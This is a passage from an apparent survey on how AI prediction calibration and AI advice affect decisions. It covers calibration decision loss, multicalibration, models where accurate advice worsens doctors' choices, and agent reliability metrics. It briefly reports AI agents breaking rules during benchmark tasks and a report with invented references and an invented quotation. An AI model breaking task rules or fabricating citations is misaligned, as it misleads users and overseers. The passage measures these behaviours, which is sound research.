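No real system is perfectly calibrated, and how close current AI models come is a matter for measurement. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). If $n_i$ of $n$ patients get the prediction $q_i$, and a share $\hat q_i$ of those patients are ill, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\,\lvert q_i-\hat q_i\rvert$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated system, but it can be a poor measure of how much miscalibration harms decisions.

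Suppose a system gives every patient a 30% chance of illness when the true rate is 40%, so that its ECE is 0.1. A doctor who treats patients above a threshold of 10% treats everyone and loses nothing, because that is also the best choice at 40%. A second doctor has a threshold of 35%, with a benefit of 0.65 from treating an ill patient and a harm of 0.35 from treating a healthy one. This doctor treats nobody and gets 0, while treating everybody would have yielded $0.4\times0.65-0.6\times0.35=0.05$ per patient. If benefit and harm always add up to 1, the loss varies with the threshold as follows.

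| Action threshold | Choice at the stated 30% | Best choice at the true 40% | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Treat | Treat | 0 |
| 31% | Don't treat | Treat | 0.09 |
| 35% | Don't treat | Treat | 0.05 |
| 39% | Don't treat | Treat | 0.01 |
| 50% | Don't treat | Don't treat | 0 |

Only doctors whose thresholds lie between the stated and the true probability lose anything. Doctors with thresholds just above 30% lose the most, because the true risk of the patients they leave untreated is furthest above their threshold.

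A system with a larger ECE can do less harm. In an example from Hu and Wu, a system predicts 40% for half the cases, where the true frequency is 20%, and 60% for the other half, where it is 80%. Its ECE is 0.2, twice that of the previous example. Someone with a threshold of 50% still makes every decision correctly, because each prediction is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency.

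Hu and Wu therefore propose measuring miscalibration by the payoff it costs. For a given decision problem, they calculate how much the face-value user's average payoff would rise if the system replaced each prediction with the true frequency behind it. Calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, with any number of actions:

$$\mathrm{CDL}=\sup_{S}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[S(a^*(\hat p),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[S(a^*(p),y)\big]\Big)$$

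Here $\hat p$ is the true frequency among cases with prediction $p$, and $a^*$ is the best action if a given probability is true. Payoffs must be limited because doubling every payoff would double the loss.

For the system that gives 30% instead of 40%, the worst decision problem has a payoff of 1 for treating an ill patient, slightly more than 3/7 for leaving a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise. The threshold for treatment is then just above 30%, so a user who takes the 30% at face value treats nobody and gets about $0.6\times3/7=0.26$ per patient. Treating everyone would give 0.40. The CDL is the difference, about 0.14. It is larger than the losses in the table mainly because these payoffs use the whole range from 0 to 1.

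The two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le\mathrm{CDL}\le2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

Systems exist close to both ends of this range. Gopalan and Hu describe one that always predicts 50% when the true rate is slightly higher, say 60%. Its ECE is then 0.1. Someone who scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one sees no reason to prefer either answer. If they always answer "no", they are right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.2, which is the most that an ECE of 0.1 allows.

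At the other end, suppose a system's predictions are spread evenly between 10% and 100% and each is ten points too high. Its ECE is also 0.1. But a person with a threshold of 50% chooses wrongly only when the prediction is between 50% and 60%, which is a ninth of cases. In the same guessing problem, they lose 0.1 on average in those cases, or about 0.011 overall. This is the largest loss these predictions can cause in any bounded decision problem.

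Two systems with the same ECE can differ by a factor of 18 in the worst harm they cause to someone who trusts them. A small ECE means that no user loses much by trusting the system, but users may lose little even when the ECE is large. A hospital with a known threshold can skip both ECE and worst-case harm, and instead check whether predictions near that threshold are on the correct side of it.

The difference also matters in the game against the opponent who controls the weather. Hu and Wu found a forecasting method whose CDL after $n$ days is at most on the order of $\log n/\sqrt n$. No method can guarantee that ECE shrinks as fast.

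### Calibration for a known set of decisions

With many possible diagnoses, full calibration becomes very hard to check. Each forecast is a list of probabilities, one for each diagnosis. Full calibration requires that, among all the cases given the same list, every diagnosis occurs as often as the list states. A system that rounds to the nearest 10% has 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no question but 92,378 for ten diagnoses, and hardly any of those would turn up often enough to check.

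Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, respond by asking for less. Their condition, decision calibration, starts from a set of loss functions that users might have. A loss function $\ell$ works like a payoff with the sign reversed, so that smaller is better. For every loss in the set, and every rule $\delta$ that would be best for some loss in the set with the same actions, they require

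$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat y,\delta(p))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\delta(p))\big]$$

where $y$ is the real diagnosis and $\hat y$ is an imaginary one drawn from the predicted probabilities. In words, a user who works out the average loss of a rule from the predictions alone gets the right answer.

For a user in the set, under the condition, each of these rules has a real loss equal to its predicted loss. Taking predictions at face value minimises predicted loss by definition. It therefore also minimises real loss among these rules, so the user can't gain by switching to another.

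Zhao and colleagues show that some familiar, weaker kinds of calibration amount to decision calibration for a narrow set of users. Developers often check calibration only for the most likely answer, for example by testing whether top diagnoses given an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. This is enough for a user who either names a disease or answers "I don't know", and who loses 1 for a wrong name and some fixed smaller amount for declining. But a doctor deciding whether to remove a mole that has an 80% chance of being harmless also needs to know whether the other 20% is melanoma or something trivial, which this check doesn't cover.

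Zhao and colleagues mainly show that decision calibration is feasible for all users who choose among a limited number of actions. The data it requires grow polynomially with the number of actions and diagnoses, while the data required for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of diagnoses. They also give a method for adjusting an existing system to meet the condition. They report that it led to better decisions than earlier recalibration methods in tests on classifiers of skin lesions and of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But a user whose losses are outside the chosen set has no guarantee, so developers have to know something about who will use the system and for what.

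### Testing and repairing a system from data

Even for yes-or-no questions, calibration is hard to measure, because a tiny change in the forecasts can change the ECE greatly. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the other half. It never rains on the first set of days and always rains on the second. The forecaster's ECE is about 0.5, and someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day. Yet moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated.

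A common workaround is to sort predictions into bins and compare averages, but Gopalan and Hu note that in a nearly identical example the measured error switches between zero and almost 0.5, depending on whether the number of bins is even or odd. Researchers have therefore developed measures that barely move when predictions barely move. The distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated, which is 0.01 points for the rain forecaster. Smooth calibration error is closely related. It is the largest value of

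$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(p)\,(y-p)\big]$$

over all weights $w$ between −1 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction does. If the weights could jump, the largest value would be the ECE. Because they can't, errors in opposite directions at 49.99% and 50.01% almost cancel.

These measures are easier to estimate, but a system can score well on them and still mislead every user with a threshold of 50%. Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to the predictions. With noise much larger than 0.02 points, the two forecasts become almost indistinguishable, so the person with the umbrella is wrong about half the time instead of always. More noise hides more of these tiny, misleading differences but also blurs real ones. When the amount of noise balances these two effects, a distance to calibration of $\varepsilon$ leads to a decision loss of the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$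 of 0.0001 becomes a loss of the order of 0.01. Hartline and colleagues also prove that no repair using only the predictions, without the outcomes, can guarantee a smaller order of loss.

Outcome data make more possible, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite amount is enough to estimate CDL in general. Suppose a system gives predictions to so many decimal places that they hardly ever repeat. In one case, each prediction is the patient's true probability. In another, a single toss of a coin, weighted to match the prediction, has fixed the same result for every patient who gets that number. Someone who knew the result for each number would never make a mistake, so taking the predictions at face value leads to avoidable mistakes only in the second case. The records from the two cases look the same until a number repeats. With a million possible numbers, repeats become likely only after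 roughly a thousand patients, and with unlimited precision they may never come.

Gopalan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the face-value user with people who follow simpler rules. One natural choice is to allow only corrections that never reverse the order of predictions, so that a patient with a higher prediction never gets a lower corrected one. The face-value user's loss relative to the best such correction can be estimated from data, and halving the margin of error takes a little over four times as many cases.

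If the only restriction on the corrections is that they change gradually as the prediction changes, no finite sample is enough for estimation. A gradual correction can be just above 50% for one prediction and just below it for the next, so a user with a threshold of 50% could still read any code. Estimation becomes possible again if users' losses also change gradually with the prediction, but the losses of anyone who switches action at a threshold jump at that threshold.

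The same work supports two corrections that practitioners already use. The first, isotonic regression, starts from the observed frequency at each prediction. Whenever a higher prediction has a lower frequency than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average. Suppose equal numbers of patients have predictions of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the observed frequencies are 12%, 25% and 19%. The last two are in the wrong order, so the corrected predictions are 12%, 22% and 22%. With enough data, the result is about as good as the best order-preserving correction for every bounded decision problem at once. A developer can therefore make one correction without asking users about their thresholds.

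The second repair divides predictions into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this competes with a wider class of corrections, including some that reverse the order of predictions. In the rain example, isotonic regression would merge the two forecasts into 50%, which is calibrated but useless. Two equal bins would turn 49.99% into 100% and 50.01% into 0%, so the person deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be right every day. These results cover yes-or-no questions, and Gopalan and colleagues leave open how to extend them to large numbers of possible answers.

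### Subgroups and single cases

Suppose a calibrated system gives 1,000 patients a 20% chance of illness, and 200 of them are ill. A hundred of the patients have a history of kidney disease, and 60 of those are ill, compared with 140 of the other 900. A doctor who treats only patients with a predicted risk of at least 40% would treat nobody. If treating an ill patient has a benefit of 0.6 and treating a healthy one does harm of 0.4, treating only the patients with a history of kidney disease would have gained $60\times0.6-40\times0.4=20$. Missing this gain is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only rules based on the prediction alone. Measuring calibration over all patients would not reveal the loss to those with a history of kidney disease.

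The main reply is multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires a system to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, as well as overall. The proof at the start of this section then applies within each group, so a user gains nothing by also considering that a patient belongs to one of them. A multicalibrated system could not give 20% to both sets of patients in the example if patients with kidney disease were one of its groups.

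Multicalibration also rules out the forecaster who says 10% about everyone, because that forecast fails as soon as one group has a different rate of illness. To pass, a forecaster has to find real differences between patients. Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger result. If the collection of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated system does about as well as the best predictor in a benchmark class, across a large family of loss functions at once.

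What calibration guarantees depends largely on which groups are in the collection. Suppose 400 patients, split equally among old and young people with and without diabetes, all get a prediction of 20%.

| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 of 100 ill | 10 of 100 ill |
| Young | 10 of 100 ill | 30 of 100 ill |

The prediction is correct for the old, the young, people with diabetes and people without it, because 40 of 200 are ill in each of these groups. It is still ten points too low for old people with diabetes. Adding groups that combine age and diabetes fixes this, but brings back the problem of small groups. Gopalan and Hu accept that the choice of groups has to depend on the available data and computing power.

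No version of calibration guarantees that a probability is right for a single patient, because nobody observes a patient's probability of being ill, only whether the patient is ill. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds on average over a population and should not be read as a promise about individual decisions. Gopalan and Hu point out that predictions may miss badly because the outcome is a matter of chance or because it follows a pattern too complicated for the system to detect, and that the size of the error doesn't distinguish the two. A patient who asks whether 20% is right for them can at best learn which groups the developers checked and how many people were in each.

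## Models in which informative advice makes decisions worse

The guarantees for calibrated predictions cover a user who bases each decision on the system's probability alone. Doctors usually know other things about a patient, and they can order more tests after reading the advice. Two mathematical models from 2026 show that accurate advice can make decisions worse in such cases. In one, people count the same evidence twice. In the other, they reason perfectly but stop looking for evidence that would have improved the decision.

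### What advice adds to what a person already knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of AI information as the extra payoff an ideal user could get from the advice on top of what they already know. If $H$ is the person's own information and $A$ is the advice, then in the notation used above for Good's theorem it is

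$$v(A\mid H)=R(H,A)-R(H)$$

The value of advice to someone who has other evidence can differ greatly from its value on its own. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system, working from separate evidence, each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 50%, neither source is useful alone, but together they identify about half of the ill patients. By contrast, an AI system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing to what the expert knows, however accurate it is.

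By Good's theorem, the marginal value is never negative. But real users can misuse advice, and Amin and colleagues call the resulting loss the behavioural penalty. The actual gain from advice is then

$$\text{gain}=v(A\mid H)-\text{behavioural penalty}$$

so advice makes decisions worse whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value. For someone who has to state a probability and loses the square of the error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the probability they state and the one an ideal user would state.

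The equation is almost true by definition, so it can't predict anything without an account of how people misuse advice. Amin and colleagues use correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann had demonstrated this habit in experiments on how people form beliefs.

### Counting the same test twice

Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and a test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. A positive result is four times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one (a likelihood ratio of 4), so it raises the odds of illness from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. An AI system reads the same result and correctly reports that the evidence multiplies the odds by four. A doctor who treats this report as a second piece of evidence multiplies by four again and gets odds of 16:9, or 64%.

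With an action threshold of 50%, the doctor should treat nobody, and does so without the AI system. With it, the doctor treats everyone who tests positive, which among 1,000 patients means 80 ill people and 180 healthy ones. If treating an ill person adds 1 to the payoff and treating a healthy person subtracts 1, the payoff falls from 0 to −100. The AI system reads the test correctly every time, but the doctor already has the result, so the system's marginal value is zero and the whole loss is behavioural penalty.

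If the AI system had read a separate test of the same accuracy, patients with two positive results would have had a 64% chance of being ill, as the doctor calculated. Both tests would have been positive for 64 ill patients and 36 healthy ones, and treating them all would have gained 28. The same doctor doing the same arithmetic therefore gains 28 with one system and loses 100 with another that is equally reliable.

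Double counting doesn't always change the decision. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 10% treats after a positive test whether she counts the result once (31%) or twice (64%). Counting a negative result twice lowers the probability from 2.7% to 0.7%, which changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those figures. But double counting always makes a doctor's stated probability less accurate on average. Here it worsens the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.104.

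### Three patterns as AI systems improve

In practice a person and an AI system will often share only some of their evidence. Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of clues about an unknown quantity. The person has some of the clues and the AI system has some, and each averages their own. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so it grows with the number of clues. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, $\tau_H$ the person's and $\tau_A$ the AI system's, and let $T$ be the sum of all three. A person who takes all the AI system's clues to be new then has an average squared error of

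$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

The error would be $1/T$ if the clues really were all new, and overlap increases it by the factor in brackets. The table gives the error when $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1, for the three degrees of overlap that Amin and colleagues plot.

| Average squared error | AI precision 0.4 | AI precision 0.8 | AI precision 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
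| AI alone | 0.714 | 0.556 | 0.465 |
| Person with AI, 45% overlap | 0.479 | 0.449 | 0.422 |
| Person with AI, 67% overlap | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.473 |
| Person with AI, 85% overlap | 0.535 | 0.531 | 0.514 |

When overlap is below 50%, advice always helps, because most of the AI system's clues are new to the person. With 45% overlap, the person with AI does better than either alone until the AI system is about 1.55 times as precise as the person. After that, the AI system does better alone. At this point the AI system still lacks about 30% of the person's clues, but double counting the shared clues now harms decisions more than the extra clues improve them.

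A weak AI system does harm when overlap is intermediate, which with these numbers means 50% to 75%. At 67% overlap, the person's error rises with the system's precision until the system is 29% as precise as the person, and then falls. The advice becomes helpful once the system has 68% of the person's precision, and above about 110% the system does better alone. When the system's precision is 0.4, an ideal user would reduce the error by 0.013, but the penalty is 0.023.

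When overlap exceeds 75%, it is always best for either the person or the AI system to work alone, whichever is more precise.

The last column also shows that an AI system's own accuracy may be a poor guide to its usefulness. The system alone has an error of 0.465 whatever the overlap, but the person using it has an error of 0.422 when overlap is low and 0.514 when it is high, which is worse than having no AI system. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training systems to predict what people miss.

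They also argue that overlap should stay roughly constant as systems improve. If a new version draws more clues at random from the same pool, the person will already have about the same share of them. This would stop being true if the system gained a new kind of data, or if people changed what they look at.

### Distrust as protection

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, include all the researchers behind the first model, and they relax several of its assumptions. Decisions are yes or no and count as right or wrong, people may be partly aware of the overlap, and they may give the AI system's evidence less than full weight. If someone ignores the overlap and gives the AI evidence a weight of $\beta$, a weak system does harm only when

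$$\lambda>1-\frac{\beta}{2}$$

With full weight, the cutoff is again 50%. With half weight, it rises to 75%.

In the testing example, a doctor who gives the AI report half weight multiplies the odds by 2 (the square root of 4) instead of 4. The result is 8:9, or 47%, so the doctor correctly treats nobody. But the doctor would also arrive at 47% if the AI system had read a separate test, and would then miss the gain of 28. The best weight therefore depends on the overlap, which the doctor may not know.

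Kong and colleagues estimated both quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Workers gave the AI's evidence about 28% of the weight an ideal user would, and at that weight a system could do harm only if overlap exceeded 86%. Kong and colleagues could also rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but the overlap was too small to show how aware of it workers were.

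These users were therefore far from the region where double counting does harm. However, the estimates come from school and university-style questions, and overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning. A radiologist and an AI system looking at the same scan probably overlap much more. Kong and colleagues say their method could be applied to radiology, which would help show whether double counting is a serious danger there.

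### Advice that stops a rational search

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) assumes a user who makes none of these errors. The user updates correctly on the advice, decides how much more information to gather, for example by ordering tests or reading old records, and then acts. The user maximises the payoff of the final action minus the cost of gathering the information. Chen and colleagues judge the result by the payoff alone, since people who evaluate decisions often can't observe the effort behind them. This payoff, which they call gross utility, is decision quality as defined at the start.

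In most of their examples, the cost of a search is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, $-\sum_x p_x\log p_x$, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest when every state is equally likely.

In their main example, a patient has a 30% chance of having a mild condition, a 10% chance of having a severe one, and a 60% chance of having one that makes treatment dangerous. Treatment is worth 1 to a patient with the mild condition, 3 to one with the severe condition and −3 to one it endangers. Leaving any patient untreated is worth 0. The AI system can always tell whether a condition is severe, but it can't tell the other two conditions apart. The table scales the results to 1,000 patients.

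| | Patients | Payoff if treated | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment dangerous | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| **Total payoff** | | | **364** | **300** |
| Cost of search | | | 244 | 0 |
| **Payoff minus cost** | | | **120** | **300** |

Without the AI system, the doctor investigates every patient and finds most of the severe cases and nearly half of the mild ones. With the system, whose advice is never wrong, the doctor treats the 100 severe patients and investigates nobody. Severe patients gain 43, because the doctor no longer misses any, and patients for whom treatment is dangerous gain 26. But the mild patients lose 133, so the total payoff falls by 64, or 17.6%.

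The doctor stops searching because, among patients who aren't severe, telling the mild ones from the rest perfectly would gain only 0.33 per patient and take effort equivalent to 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that a less thorough search wouldn't be worthwhile either. Before the advice, an investigation was worthwhile because it could also find severe patients, who are worth three times as much. The AI system now identifies those patients, which removes the doctor's reason to investigate. Chen and colleagues prove that the result holds under small changes to the probabilities and payoffs.

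Advice can also redirect a search without stopping it. According to *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), Cheng's *Deterrence, diversion, and encouragement* (2023) studies how free information can deter, divert or encourage costly learning. Chen and colleagues give an example with four categories of patient. A correct classification is worth 30 for a patient in any of the three serious categories and 5 for a routine patient. Search is expensive, and 62% of patients are routine. Without advice, the user only tries to distinguish the serious categories and never classifies anyone as routine. In four cases out of five, the advice raises the probability of "routine" to 70%. The user then chooses "routine" about 85% of the time and searches less for the differences between the serious categories, which matter more. The average payoff falls from 4.59 to 4.57, a loss of only about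 0.6%.

### Why two states are safe and three are not

A single condition determines whether advice can do this kind of harm. Let $G(\mu)$ be the expected payoff of the final action for a user who starts with belief $\mu$ and then searches as much as suits them, before subtracting the cost. Advice changes the belief to $\mu_y$ with probability $\alpha_y$, and these new beliefs average out to the original one. The advice does no harm if

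$$\sum_y \alpha_y\,G(\mu_y)\ \ge\ G(\mu)$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for every signal and every starting belief if and only if $G$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In the treatment example, $G$ is 0.364 at the original belief. After the advice, it is 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, so its average falls to 0.3.

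If the user can't search, $G$ is the payoff of the best immediate action. That payoff is always convex, which is another way of stating Good's theorem. Search can make $G$ non-convex because the user chooses how much to search based on payoff minus cost, while $G$ includes only the payoff.

With two states, $G$ stays convex. Suppose treatment is worth 1 if a patient is ill and −1 if the patient is healthy. Suppose the doctor finds searching worthwhile when the probability of illness is between 20% and 80%, and continues until it reaches one of those limits. At 20% the doctor doesn't treat and gets 0, and at 80% the doctor treats and gets 0.6. Starting from 50%, the search is equally likely to end at either limit, so the average is 0.3. Advice that moves half the patients to 20% and half to 80% ends all search, but the average is still 0.3. If the advice is weaker, the doctor completes the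 search and also gets 0.3. Advice that moves half the patients to 10% and half to 90% raises the average to 0.4. The advice replaces the search only when it is at least as informative as the search would have been.

The general proof uses the same idea. Between the two limits, search replaces part of a convex curve with a straight line joining the ends of that part, and the whole curve remains convex. The result holds for any number of actions, any payoffs and any search cost equal to the average reduction in some measure of uncertainty. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) had studied the problem with two states and two actions. According to Chen and colleagues, machine predictions never lower decision quality in that case.

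With three states, a belief has two dimensions. Advice can change the user's belief along one of them, such as whether the patient's illness is severe, and this can change whether the other is worth learning about. Medical decisions often involve more than two relevant possibilities, so the two-state result offers limited reassurance. Even with more than two states, advice can't lower the payoff under entropy costs if the task is to name the correct category and either every category matters equally or there are only three.

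### More informative advice can be worse before it is better

The treatment example also shows why gradually improving a system may not gradually improve decisions. If the severity flag is available for a share $p$ of the 1,000 patients, chosen at random, and the doctor knows which ones, the total payoff is $364-64p$. As $p$ rises to 1, the advice becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense, but the payoff falls steadily from 364 to 300.

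Suppose the system is improved further, so that it identifies the exact condition for a random share $q$ of patients and still gives only the severity flag for the rest. Knowing every condition would let the doctor treat all the mild and severe patients, for a payoff of 600. The payoff is now $300+300q$, which passes the original 364 once $q$ exceeds about 21%. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some signal does harm, there is a path of improvements like this one, along which the payoff first falls and then rises. A trial of an early version could therefore show harm that a later version would undo, and a trial of a small improvement could show a benefit or a loss depending on how informative the system already was.

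Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the average payoff is 3.71 without advice and 3.47 when the user can interpret the advice without effort. As interpretation becomes harder, the payoff first falls to 3.45, because the user takes in less of the advice but still searches too little. It returns to 3.71 when the advice is so hard to interpret that the user ignores it.

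### Where this leaves Good's theorem

Neither model contradicts the theorem that free information can't hurt on average. The theorem requires correct updating, and the doctor in the first model updates incorrectly by counting a test twice. In the second model the doctor updates correctly but maximises payoff minus search cost, so advice can lower the payoff alone. In the treatment example, advice raises payoff minus search cost from 120 to 300.

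Chen and colleagues prove that, with entropy costs, advice never lowers the payoff minus the cost of effort. Whenever advice lowers the payoff, the user saves at least as much on search. Whether a hospital should welcome this depends on who gains and who loses. In the treatment example, the doctor saves effort worth 244 while the patients lose 64, and the patients may not consider this a good trade.

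With other search costs, advice can lower both the payoff and the payoff minus cost. Chen and colleagues repeat the treatment example with different probabilities and measure uncertainty by $1-\sum_x p_x^2$, the chance that two patients drawn at random have different conditions. Advice then lowers the payoff by 22.5% and the payoff minus cost by 21.1%. Good argued that an informed person can always act as they would have done without the information. Here the doctor can still run the original search, but it costs more on average after the advice, because the cost of a search depends on what the user believes when it begins.

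In a working-paper version of their model, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) found that highly accurate machine input can also make people think harder when they are under the greatest strain, for example from time pressure.

### Users who learn, and systems that act alone

Amin and colleagues leave learning to future work, but their model suggests that a doctor who followed up the patients given a 64% chance of illness would find that only 31% were ill. The doctor could then correct for the error without discovering that the AI system had read the same test. The doctor would need to know the outcomes of enough patients, including untreated ones, and the system would have to stay the same in the meantime. A doctor who knew which tests the system had read could avoid the mistake from the first patient.

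Learning wouldn't help in the treatment example, because the doctor there has no mistake to correct, but changing the order of events might. If the doctor investigated first and then saw the severity flag, all 100 severe patients would get treatment, along with the same 133 mild patients and 9 for whom it is dangerous. The payoff would be 407, higher than with either source alone. But a doctor who knew the flag was coming would have less reason to investigate, so a hospital might have to require the investigation.

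The other remedy is to let the AI system decide alone. In the model of overlapping clues, an ideal user with AI never does worse than the AI system alone. But Amin and colleagues conclude that, as AI systems improve, they will eventually do better alone than with people who neglect overlap, unless people get better at using them. Kong and colleagues turn this into a rule: withhold advice from a system that is too weak, show it when the person with AI does best, and let the system decide alone once it is strong enough. They warn that the rule comes from a simplified model and needs testing before it is used in medicine or hiring.

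Automation would not improve the payoff in the treatment example. Acting alone, the AI system would treat only the 100 severe patients, for a payoff of 300. The doctor achieves the same payoff with the system's advice and 64 more without it.

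## Tests of AI systems on their own

The AI system's reliability was a given in both models of harmful advice. Developers and outside researchers usually measure it by running a system on tasks with known answers and counting how many it gets right. These tests involve no user, so they measure only the first step on the path from evidence to outcome.

### Twelve metrics besides accuracy

Many recent tests concern AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as searching the web or changing database records. Most benchmarks report one accuracy figure from one run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve more metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "reliability" for these four properties and keep it separate from accuracy, so their term differs from process reliability.

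The main consistency metric, outcome consistency, compares several runs of each task. If the agent solves a task in a share $p$ of the runs, that task scores $(2p-1)^2$, and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores $(2\times0.8-1)^2=0.36$. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest is just as accurate but scores 1.

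| | Same 80 of 100 tasks every time | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one run | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

A user who can recognise a correct answer should prefer the inconsistent agent, because running it a few times will almost always produce one. A user who can't may prefer the consistent agent, because they can learn from experience which tasks not to give it.

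The score of 0.36 is also correct only if the success rates are known exactly. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with so few runs an agent can look consistent by luck. The agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and one with a 50% chance would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Three other metrics compare an agent's runs by the kinds of action it takes, the order of those actions, and the time and money it uses.

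Robustness is the agent's accuracy under some disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are faults such as a search tool that times out, harmless changes such as a new date format, and rewordings of the instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions has a prompt robustness of 0.75.

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. They then calculate one minus the expected calibration error, one minus the Brier score, and discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination matters to anyone who can check only some of the answers. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and its user has time to check 20. Checking the 20 answers with the lowest confidence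 finds all 20 errors if confidence is always lower on failures than on successes, but only about four if confidence is unrelated to success.

The two safety metrics are the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules and the average severity of its breaches in the other tasks. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The combined score is one minus the product of the probability of a breach and the average severity. An agent that breaks rules in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.95, as does one that breaks them in 5% of tasks with an average severity of 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

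### How the metrics moved as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, while τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or new bookings.

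Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models already handled faults and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded.

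Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Newer models therefore estimate their overall success rate on GAIA better, but are no better at identifying which answers are wrong.

One objection is that developers could simply pursue accuracy, because a perfect agent would automatically be consistent and calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues agree about a perfect agent but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. A bigger weakness is that their evidence is narrow. They used two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, and an older AI model, GPT-4o, judged the breaches of rules.

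The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. A confident and correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks raised measured accuracy and predictability for nearly all the agents.

### Finding the facts and reasoning from them

An agent can fail because it has the wrong information or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the right information. Goldman's conditional reliability covers only the second kind of failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Better reasoning from that document would not have prevented this error. The paper also cites a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained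 nonexistent references and an invented court quotation.

Suppose a system finds the right sources for 80% of questions and reasons correctly from them 95% of the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses, it would be right about 76% of the time. Perfect sourcing would raise this to 95%, but perfect reasoning would raise it only to 80%. A developer can't tell from a score based on final answers which of the two to work on. Such a score also includes lucky answers as successes, whereas Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure.

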